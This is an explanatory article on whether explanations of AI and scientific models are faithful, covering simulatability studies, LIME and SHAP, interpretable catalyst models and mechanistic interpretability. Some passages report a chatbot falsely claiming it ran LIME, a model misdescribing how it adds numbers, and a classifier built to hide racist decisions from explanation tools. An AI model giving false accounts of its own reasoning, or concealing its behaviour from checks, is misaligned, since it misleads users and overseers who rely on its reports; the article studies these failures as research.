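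One of the medical questions concerns a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice. When Matton and colleagues deleted the statement that she was alert and oriented, Claude's preferred treatment changed from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. Yet none of Claude's rationales had cited her mental state, while all of them cited her blood pressure and pulse, which affected its choice much less.

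But deleting the word "anorexic" also had very little effect, although every rationale cited the eating disorder. The researchers suspect that the models could infer the disorder from the patient's refusal of meals and her belief that she was overweight. Sampling each question 50 times accounts for unstable answers but not for this redundancy. Replacing a fact works better than deleting it because it leaves no gap for the model to fill. Matton and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on social bias, but not in medicine, where they found it hard to judge what a small change in a test result should imply.

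### Predicting the answer to a similar case

A rationale might instead be useful for predicting how the model will behave next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. Another language model, acting as the observer, receives the description, the prediction and a description of a second patient who differs from the first in one or two respects. The observer then guesses what the model will predict for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

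The researchers call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If observers guess correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean that observers make no errors with the explanation, and a negative gain means that they make more errors with it than without it. The same comparison works for explanations that a separate algorithm computes, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

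Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas. On average, every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 35% when measured as a share of the gap to perfect accuracy. Gains ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Even a perfect explanation could not produce a gain of 100%, because a model sometimes answers the same question differently. An observer that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have gained 78%, compared with 36% from the model's actual explanations.

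The gain varied widely between topics, which the averages don't show. It was 43% on the diabetes cases but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made observers worse at predicting its behaviour (a gain of −30%).

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their observers guessed wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, and in 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The definition does not require the observers to have guessed correctly beforehand, so they would have got some of these cases wrong anyway.

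In one such case, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, giving the reason that a car should not actively steer into people. When the genders were swapped, both chose to swerve into the men. A rule against swerving applies equally to both versions, so it cannot explain why the answers differ. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part. Still, concealed bias doesn't seem to be the main source of misleading explanations. In the income dataset, such explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

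The explanations that users see also predicted the Qwen models' answers better than the chains of thought did, although they averaged 135 words, against 722 for the chains of thought. Young found that models mention hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A short final rationale can apparently summarise what usually affects a model's answers better than the chain of thought does, and still leave out an unusual influence.

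### Where the gain comes from

An explanation might help observers simply because it gives a sensible reason for the answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped observers more for all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

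In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job soon. GPT-5.2's main reason was her short time at the company, and Claude's was her low salary in an entry-level position. GPT-5.2 predicted that a similar employee with longer service and more education would stay, while Claude predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer about the second employee correctly from that model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

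Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. The advantage is real but small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, or 88% as much. For the other families, the share was between 91% and 95%. An outside model has no access to the computation that produced the answer, but it can draw on general knowledge, such as which symptoms usually matter in heart disease. The remaining advantage may not require introspection either, since a model that generally gives weight to length of service will tend to do so both when it answers and when it explains.

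Explanations also help by making the model's answer seem less likely to change. Without them, observers predicted too many changes. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B, acting as the observer, wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Better observers made this mistake less often, so explanations helped them less. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 12 percentage points, but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 5.

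In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. They found that the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

People seem to gain less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. The difference is about 14 correct guesses in 700, which could be luck. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant first guessed correctly on a question about police officers, then switched to the wrong answer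 after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

The result also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Accuracy rose by six points when they added background facts and fell by two when GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions. A gain therefore depends as much on the questions and observers as on the explanations.

### Whether hint tests are losing their signal

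Mayne and colleagues developed their measure partly because they think older tests stop working as models improve. A hint test can use only the answers that a hint has changed, and hints change fewer of a stronger model's answers. Even the 30 switches in the solvent example left the acknowledgement rate uncertain. With only two switches, one of them acknowledged, the rate could be anything from about 1% to 99%. Tests that look for mistakes in a model's written reasoning also have too few cases to use when the model makes few mistakes. In support, Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, made about Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

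Young and Mehta both found many answers that followed a hint, so the signal has not disappeared yet. But Young tested open-weight models, which lag behind the best, and some of Mehta's instructions made models more likely to follow the hints, so the claim is still plausible for the strongest models. If those models rarely switched answers, that would show only that they resist the hints researchers have thought of. Their rationales might still omit other influences.

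A prediction test does not need the model to make a mistake, so it should remain usable for longer. But it also becomes harder to use as observers improve, because they need the explanation less. Gemini 3 Flash guessed correctly 79% of the time without one. Dividing by the room for improvement compensates for this in principle, but Mayne and colleagues warn that the score becomes noisier as that room shrinks.

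### Why deletion and prediction can disagree

Suppose the rationale for the polymer film says that wide spacing or thin fibres would each be enough, and this is true of the model. Deleting one finding at a time gives the rationale a score of 0 out of 2, because neither deletion changes the model's answer. But an observer who has read the rationale will correctly predict that the model keeps its answer when one finding is missing and changes it when both are. The rationale therefore gets full marks on the prediction test, which is the correct result.

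If a model changes its answer after almost any edit, the concepts it cites will get a high deletion score, but no explanation will make its answers easy to predict.

In other cases the deletion test is more reliable. Suppose a laboratory deposited its films at increasing speed over several months, and the later films were better. A model trained on the records relies on the date of each experiment, but its rationale cites the speed. Because speed increased with date, an observer who goes by speed will predict the model's answers well. But if the chemist deletes the speed, the answer stays the same because the model still has the date.

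Mayne and colleagues drew their comparison cases from real records, which keep together features that usually occur together. They did this because the method of Matton and colleagues, which changes one concept at a time, had produced unrealistic cases when they tried it, such as an executive earning less than $3,000 a month. Realistic cases are a fair test of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but they cannot separate the effect of a film's date from that of its speed. That requires an unusual case, such as a slow film made late in the series. Laboratories regularly produce unusual cases because they try untried combinations, and a rationale that predicted the model well on past records may then fail.

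### What prediction leaves open

Even a rationale that predicts every answer may not describe how the model computes them. Rudin warns that a second model can match a black box while using different features, and the same is true of a written rationale. In the experiments with swapped explanations, most of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the computation. Hong and Roth had GPT-4 and two other models write both chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, which are written after the answer and so cannot have influenced it. When language models acted as the observers, the post-hoc explanations improved their predictions slightly more than the chains of thought did. The gains were 31.5 percentage points against 30.2 for a weak observer, and 15.6 against 14.9 for a stronger one.

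An example from Karvonen and colleagues shows what input tests can reveal. A user's program had a random-number function with parameters named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function produces whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

With 30 responses to each version, this is strong evidence that the names caused the error, but it doesn't show how. Gemma may have skipped the arithmetic when the names were familiar, or done the arithmetic and then overridden the result. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not descriptions of the model's internal computation. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to study that computation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes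 a method that removes concepts from the model's activations instead of from the question and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

A rationale can also help people predict a model's answers when those answers are often wrong. On the six datasets with known answers, Gemma 3 27B was right 49.5% of the time on average, about as often as a coin toss. Its explanations still had a gain of 35%, among the highest in the study by Mayne and colleagues. A doctor who studied them would have become better at predicting Gemma's answers, but not at recognising heart disease. Similarly, explanations given with higher stated confidence were more useful for prediction, but the answers were less often right. Explanations marked "high" raised observers' accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for those marked "low". The answers marked "high" were right 57% of the time, compared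 with 68% for those marked "low".

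## Explanations computed from outside the model

Many models that scientists use don't write a rationale. A neural network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a protein, for example, usually outputs only a number. Henderson, in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, points out that a chemist can't tell from a score of 0.87 which ring or side group to change next.

Software can work out a reason for a model's output by running the model on many altered versions of the input. Bolla and colleagues did something similar when they deleted the concepts a rationale cited, but this method doesn't require anyone to propose a reason first. The usual result is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known attribution methods.

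### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They started from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain one molecule's score, the software divides the molecule into parts and makes perhaps a thousand variants, each with different parts missing. It runs the original model on all of them. It then gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the real molecule:

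weight = exp(−*D*² / σ²)

Finally, it fits a simple formula to the model's outputs, in which the variants with high weights count most:

*g* = β₀ + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient β₁ is the first part's attribution. The formula holds only near the molecule in question, and the user sets σ to decide what counts as near.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. The software starts with none of the molecule's groups, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change can depend on which groups are already present, so the software averages it over every possible order.

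Suppose a model predicts an activity of 0.2 for a molecule with neither group A nor group B, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Change when A is added | Change when B is added |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A receives 0.4 and B receives 0.3. Together they make 0.7, which is exactly the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. For *n* groups, the general formula for the share of group *i* is

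φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other groups, including the empty set. Here |*S*| is the number of groups in *S*, and *v* is the model's prediction when only those groups are present. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the groups in *S* come before *i*. With two groups, this fraction is always 1/2, which gives the averages in the table. Twenty groups have more than a million combinations, so the software usually samples them or uses shortcuts that work for certain kinds of model.

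A chemist who sees these shares will probably conclude, correctly, that A matters most, but the shares don't show the interaction between A and B, which is the main thing the model has learned about the pair. A alone adds 0.3 and B alone adds 0.2, so without any interaction the molecule with both would score 0.7, but it scores 0.9. The extra 0.2 appears only when the groups are together, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between them.

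A different model, in which A always adds 0.4 and B always adds 0.3, would produce the same two shares. The chemist can't use the attribution to tell the two models apart, although their predictions differ for a molecule with A alone (0.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second). In a more extreme case, a model predicts 0.9 if both groups are present and 0.2 otherwise. Each group then gets a share of 0.35, but if the chemist kept only one of them, the prediction would be 0.2, the same as with neither. SHAP software can calculate interactions separately for some models, but the usual bar chart doesn't show them.

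### The choice of baseline

A model's input must be a complete molecule, so the software has to put something in place of a missing group. The example used the bare scaffold. Many users instead take the replacement from a background set of other molecules, which can reverse the result.

Suppose the baseline is the laboratory's current series of compounds, all of which have A and none of which have B. Replacing A with the group the series has in that position changes nothing, because that group is also A. The starting prediction is now 0.5, A receives 0 and B receives 0.4. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the molecule scores higher than the bare scaffold, and the second explains why it scores higher than the rest of the series. If a chart omits the baseline, the reader has to guess which comparison it explains.

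### Disagreement between methods

LIME and SHAP can also give different results for the same prediction. If the user sets σ so high that all four versions of the molecule count about equally, LIME gives A 0.4 and B 0.3, as SHAP does. If σ is so low that only the closest variants count, the coefficients approach 0.5 and 0.4, the amounts lost when only A or only B is removed. These add up to more than the whole effect because each includes the full interaction between the two groups.

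Attribution methods agree on the ranking when there are two groups, but often disagree when there are dozens. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular methods often disagreed and that practitioners resolved the disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb. This is a problem for scientists, who may keep the chart that fits their hypothesis. It would be better to decide first what the attribution is for. Someone who wants to know what happens if A is removed needs the 0.5, and can get it by running the model once without A.

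### Attributions that fail to reflect the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple check for saliency maps, which are attributions for images that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. The check replaces an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so its explanations should change.

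When the researchers randomised the model's upper layers, the maps from some methods, such as plain gradients, changed. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. People find such maps convincing because the outlines fall on the object. But a method whose maps stay the same when the model is randomised can't be explaining what the model has learned.

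*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows that a biased classifier can be built to produce misleading LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods test a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish these inputs from real ones. They then built a classifier for criminal defendants in Florida that used race alone when the input looked real and a harmless feature when it looked artificial. Real defendants would get racist decisions, while the explanations pointed to the harmless feature. The attack worked to some extent on both methods but was more effective against LIME.

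A chemist's model is unlikely to contain such a trap, but it may still behave strangely on artificial molecules because its training data included nothing like them. The attribution would then reflect that strange behaviour as well as the model's ordinary behaviour.

The most general result comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), which covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sum of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties. The paper proves that when the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions about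 the model's behaviour, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

Suppose a model scores molecules only by their number of fluorine atoms. It predicts 0.5 for the baseline molecule, which has none, and 0.9 for one with three. By completeness, the attribution to fluorine count is +0.4. A chemist cannot tell from this whether to add a fourth fluorine, because the attribution would be +0.4 whether the model predicts 1.0 or 0.2 for four atoms.

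The theorems concern what can happen, so they don't make every SHAP chart useless. If a model is close to additive, the shares are informative, but the chart doesn't show whether it is. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs, which here means getting its prediction for four fluorines.

### Tests on molecules with known answers

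Chemists can test attributions properly only if they know which atoms are responsible for a property, and for most real properties they don't. In *Using Attribution to Decode Binding Mechanism in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2019), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues made up rules for "binding" that depended on whether a molecule contained certain fragments, so they knew which atoms were responsible. They labelled a large set of molecules by these rules and trained neural networks on the labels.

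Some networks classified the held-out molecules perfectly but had learned spurious correlations. The attributions helped expose this by highlighting the wrong atoms, and the researchers used this to construct molecules that fooled the networks. An attribution can therefore correctly show what a model relies on even when the model has learned the wrong rule. A chemist who didn't know the correct rule would see only a perfect test score and a picture of the molecule with the wrong atoms highlighted.

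Real measurements give a rougher test. Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and Weskamp's *Benchmarking Molecular Feature Attribution Methods with Activity Cliffs* (2022) used pairs of compounds that are nearly identical but differ greatly in measured activity. The small part that differs must account for the change in activity, so a good attribution should pick it out. Older machine-learning models combined with simple colouring methods tended to do this better than graph neural networks, a newer type that takes a molecule's atoms and bonds as input. The newest model therefore may not be the best choice for a laboratory that wants explanations as well as predictions.

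Henderson describes a more encouraging case, in which the explanation was a counterfactual, a similar molecule for which the model predicts the opposite. Some compounds clump together in laboratory tests and give false positives. Researchers trained a model to recognise them, then used it to find a close relative of clioquinol, a compound known to clump, that should stay dispersed. They made the proposed compound, and it stayed dispersed. This is a single success, but counterfactuals have the advantage that chemists can test them in the laboratory.

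### Turning attributions into prose

A table of attributions is hard to read, so developers increasingly have a language model turn it into sentences. Suppose the language model receives a baseline of 0.2, a prediction of 0.9, and shares of 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. It might write that the molecule is active mainly because A forms a hydrogen bond with the protein, while B helps the molecule fit the pocket.

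The ranking in that sentence comes from the table, but the hydrogen bond and the pocket come from the language model's general knowledge. The word "because" also turns a statement about a prediction into one about the molecule. This would be a mistake even if the attributions were perfect, since a faithful account of an accurate model is only an account of the model, as Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Rewording the explanation cannot restore the interaction between A and B, because the table has no entry for it.

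Software can catch some of these errors. In *How Good Is My Story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had a language model extract the rank, sign and value of each feature from such a story, then compared them with the SHAP table behind it. This finds sentences that reverse A and B or turn a negative contribution into a positive one. It can't check the claim about the hydrogen bond, because the table has no number for that. A well-designed display would keep the table next to the prose and mark sentences that make claims the table doesn't cover.

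### Calculated attributions and written ones

A language model can also write the importance scores itself instead of calculating them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares such scores with calculated ones. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as two listings for a Nikon camera. The researchers gave this task to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. With each answer, the model had to score the importance of every field and propose a counterfactual, an edited pair of records that would reverse its answer.

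The researchers then made the proposed edits and asked the models again. A counterfactual's validity is the share of these edits that reversed the answer. For edits to whole fields, validity was between 0.63 and 0.81 for the models' own proposals and between 0.82 and 1 for the algorithms'.

Much of this gap follows from how the algorithms work. One of them, CERTA, finds another record that gets the opposite answer and copies its values into the original, a few fields at a time, until the answer flips. It reports edits it has already tried, so its validity was 1 on every dataset. The language model has to predict, in one attempt, its own answer for a record it hasn't seen. Its predictions were wrong in a fifth to a third of cases, which is a problem if a scientist takes the explanation on trust, but she can test the edit herself by asking the model one more question.

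Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid system on this principle, called Ellmer, in which an algorithm tests only the fields that the language model identifies as important. Its explanations were about as good as those from the algorithms alone, and it reduced the computation needed by up to a factor of ten. The model's account thus works reasonably well as a list of things to test. This agrees with Mayne and colleagues' finding that self-explanations carry some information about how a model will behave.

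The importance scores did worse. The researchers removed the highest-ranked fields first and measured how quickly the matching deteriorated, on a scale where lower is better. The algorithms scored below 0.1, and the models' own rankings scored between 0.15 and 0.32. Rewording the instructions also changed the rankings considerably. One weakness of this measure is that it tracks how often the answers are correct rather than how often they change, but the difference in scores is large.

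The algorithms were also inconsistent. CERTA can rank whole fields or single words, and the two rankings of the same record should roughly agree. Their average correlation was 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. At 0.15, the two rankings put about 58% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers also asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. ChatGPT-5 most often replied that it had run LIME, and it quoted the formulas for the weights and the fitted line. It had not run LIME, and in several replies it said that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb resembling LIME and stated that it had not run the algorithm. Llama described a different method from one record to the next. The test was small, with 20 replies per model, but it gives good reason to check whether any software calculated the values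 when a chatbot presents a table of SHAP values.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin begins the case for interpretable models by arguing that a separate explanation of a black box can't agree with it everywhere. If it did, it would be a simpler model that does the same job, and nobody would need the black box. If the explanation agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

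Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data come as a table with meaningful columns, many models usually fit about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. Rudin's best-known example is a set of three rules that use age, sex and the number of earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules were about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, a commercial product with a secret formula that may use more than 130 pieces of information.

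One reply is that the argument depends on the kind of data. A column for age means something on its own, but a single pixel or one amino acid in a long sequence does not. Nobody has a three-rule model that predicts protein structures. Henderson makes the milder point that building interpretability into a model tends to constrain it and often reduces its predictive flexibility somewhat.

Another reply is that careful validation matters more than a readable model. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, notes that doctors have long used drugs such as aspirin and lithium because there was evidence that they worked, without knowing how. This argument is persuasive for choosing a treatment, but less so for a chemist who wants to learn something from the model that will help with the next molecule.

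In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested the assumption that readable models are easier to understand. They asked people to predict a model's output or name its most important feature in two public policy problems. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin. But people understood the readable models no better than the black boxes, partly because extra information confused them.

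Other systems are readable only in part. Henderson's examples include AstraZeneca's knowledge graph, which connects more than 14 million entities, such as diseases and drug targets, by over 130 million links. A chemist can follow the path behind one prediction link by link, but no one could take in the whole graph. It therefore fails Lipton's first criterion for transparency, that a person can step through the entire calculation.

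### A readable model of a catalyst

Rudin's case is strongest for data like chemical recipes, where each column is the amount of a known ingredient. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not Just Faster but Smarter* (March 2026) describes a search for better catalysts to turn propane into propylene, a raw material for plastics. The institute worked with the chemical company BASF and with BasCat, a laboratory that BASF shares with Berlin's universities. The team looked for the best mix of promoters, which are additives that improve a catalyst. There were more than 10¹³ possible combinations, but the team needed fewer than 50 experiments to find a catalyst that beat the current industrial reference.

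The institute calls its strategy "gray-box". It says chemists can read off the effect of each promoter and the synergies between promoters, which earlier studies had missed. An ordinary SHAP chart would hide these synergies. The announcement gives no equation, but the same department and its partners had published an earlier method in detail, which gives a good idea of how such a model can be readable, although the newer one may take a different form.

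Kunkel, Rüther and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Exploration of a Multi-Promoter Catalyst Composition Space with Limited Experiments*, studied platinum with six promoters: iron, cobalt, gallium, manganese, potassium and calcium. Their rules allowed 7,265 different mixtures, which would have taken more than 12 years to test. They spread 35 mixtures evenly over the possibilities, measured those and fitted an equation of this form:

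yield = β(Pt)·*X*(Pt) + β(Fe)·*X*(Fe) + … + β(Ca)·*X*(Ca) + up to three terms such as β(Mn,Ca)·*X*(Mn)·*X*(Ca)

Each *X* is an ingredient's share of the mixture, and the last terms represent interactions between pairs of ingredients. In the same notation, the equation for the molecule with two groups would be 0.2 + 0.3*A* + 0.2*B* + 0.2*AB*, where *A* and *B* are 1 if the group is present and 0 if not. The last term shows the interaction that disappeared from the Shapley shares. The equation is the model itself, so it is necessarily faithful to the model.

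The equation still has to fit the data. Its typical error was 0.8 percentage points of yield, only slightly more than the 0.7 by which repeated measurements of the same catalyst differed. A second equation, for how well the catalyst kept its activity, fit similarly well.

The coefficients still need careful reading, because the baseline problem arises even in a model with nothing hidden. The shares must add up to 1, so adding manganese means removing something else, and the effect depends on what is removed. Kunkel and colleagues started from a mixture in the middle of the range and, as they increased one ingredient, reduced all the others in proportion. If manganese goes from 21% to 31%, for example, calcium falls from 21% to about 18%.

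Read this way, the equations sorted the promoters into two groups. Gallium and manganese raised the yield but made the catalyst lose activity faster. Iron, cobalt, potassium and calcium did the reverse. No interaction was strong enough to overcome this trade-off. Manganese and calcium each had the best balance of benefit to harm in their group, so the team focused on them and developed a catalyst whose performance was competitive with the industrial formula, using fewer than 100 experiments in total. The synergies in the 2026 study came from a far larger set of combinations, so the two results don't contradict each other.

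Several equations with different interaction terms fitted the data about equally well, and Kunkel and colleagues averaged the ten most promising ones. Averaging makes the predictions more robust, but a chemist should be wary of basing an explanation on an interaction that appears in only some of the ten. An inconvenient consequence of Rudin's point that many models fit equally well is that several of them may be readable and give different reasons.

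The team also tested the equations where they were least reliable. They allowed promoters to drop to zero and made eight of the 100 mixtures with the highest predicted yields. The measured yields differed considerably from the predictions, but half of the mixtures gave significantly higher yields than platinum alone, and two roughly matched the industrial catalyst, at 19.6% and 21.0% against 19.9%. The promoters in those two were essentially manganese, or manganese and calcium, as expected from the coefficients. The equations don't describe what manganese does on the platinum surface, and Kunkel and colleagues present them as a guide to choosing catalysts for that kind of study.

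## Checking a rationale against the model's internals

A rationale can predict every answer a model gives and still misdescribe how the model reached those answers. For example, in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools, saying that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

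The researchers, however, found two pathways running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95, and neither pathway carries a 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned how to add.

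Claude's account would have passed the tests that use only inputs and outputs. Deleting either number changes the answer, and an observer who expects schoolbook addition will predict the sums correctly. The researchers had to examine the computation itself to find the discrepancy. This kind of work, called mechanistic interpretability, requires access to a model's weights and activations.

### Tracing and intervening

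No single unit in a language model stands for "ends in 5". Most units respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the model has more concepts to store than it has units. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units, which they call features (a different use of the word from the input features in an attribution). A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation *h* from a large dictionary of patterns:

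*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a pattern and each *z* is its strength. Training penalises the total strength, so most *z* values are zero for any given activation. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a pattern is strong and gives it a label, such as "ends in 5", which is an interpretation of what those texts have in common.

Circuit tracing maps how these features influence one another. Barez and colleagues' survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes Anthropic's version. This method replaces part of the model with a stand-in built from features, then calculates how much each active feature directly raised or lowered each later one's activation on a particular prompt. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of influences leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. The graph can have so many nodes that researchers must prune and group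 them to make it readable.

Because the stand-in only approximates the model, the graph is a hypothesis that researchers have to test on the original. They do this by intervening. In activation patching, for example, they run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and get "France". They then run it on "Rome is the capital of", copy one activation from that run and insert it into the first. If the answer changes to "Italy", the activation carried the information that mattered. In general, for a set of components *S* and a measure of performance *M*,

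effect of *S* = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with *S* replaced)

Such a test could distinguish between the two accounts of addition. If the model carried a 1, blocking the carry should make it answer 85. If it uses the two pathways, blocking the last-digit pathway should produce an answer of about the right size with an unreliable last digit.

Researchers also ask whether a circuit, meaning a group of connected components, is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour:

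necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit intact / normal performance

Suppose a model gets 90% of its sums right. It gets 18% right without the circuit and 63% right with only the circuit intact. Necessity is then 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.8, and sufficiency is 0.63/0.90 = 0.7. Removing an equally large random set of components gives a baseline, since almost any damage may hurt performance.

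Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. One reason is that several pathways can do the same job, which also caused problems for the deletion tests.

Tracing has other gaps. The method holds fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, so the graph cannot show why the model drew on one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues reported that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are mostly the successes. Adding two numbers is also a much smaller task than choosing the next polymer to make, and nobody has traced scientific reasoning of that length in comparable detail.

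### Natural language autoencoders

Attribution graphs take expertise to read, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents Anthropic's method, which starts with copies of the model under study, the target. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the target and writes a short text about it. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone.

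Nobody knows what a correct description of an activation would be, so the training never checks the text directly. It rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the original:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*t*)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *t* is the verbalizer's text and *R*(*t*) is the reconstruction. In each round of training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely, while standard training reduces the reconstructor's errors.

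The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*. If that error is 10 and the reconstructor's is 3, the fraction is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reinforcement learning raised the fraction for the open-weight Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

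A fraction of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which odd word choices carry the information. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

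How training starts is a greater concern. The verbalizer first learns to imitate guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which read a passage and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This stage alone brings the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that starting from plausible guesses based on the input introduces unknown biases.

### Testing the descriptions

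One test is to edit a description and see whether the target behaves accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

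Δ = *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text)

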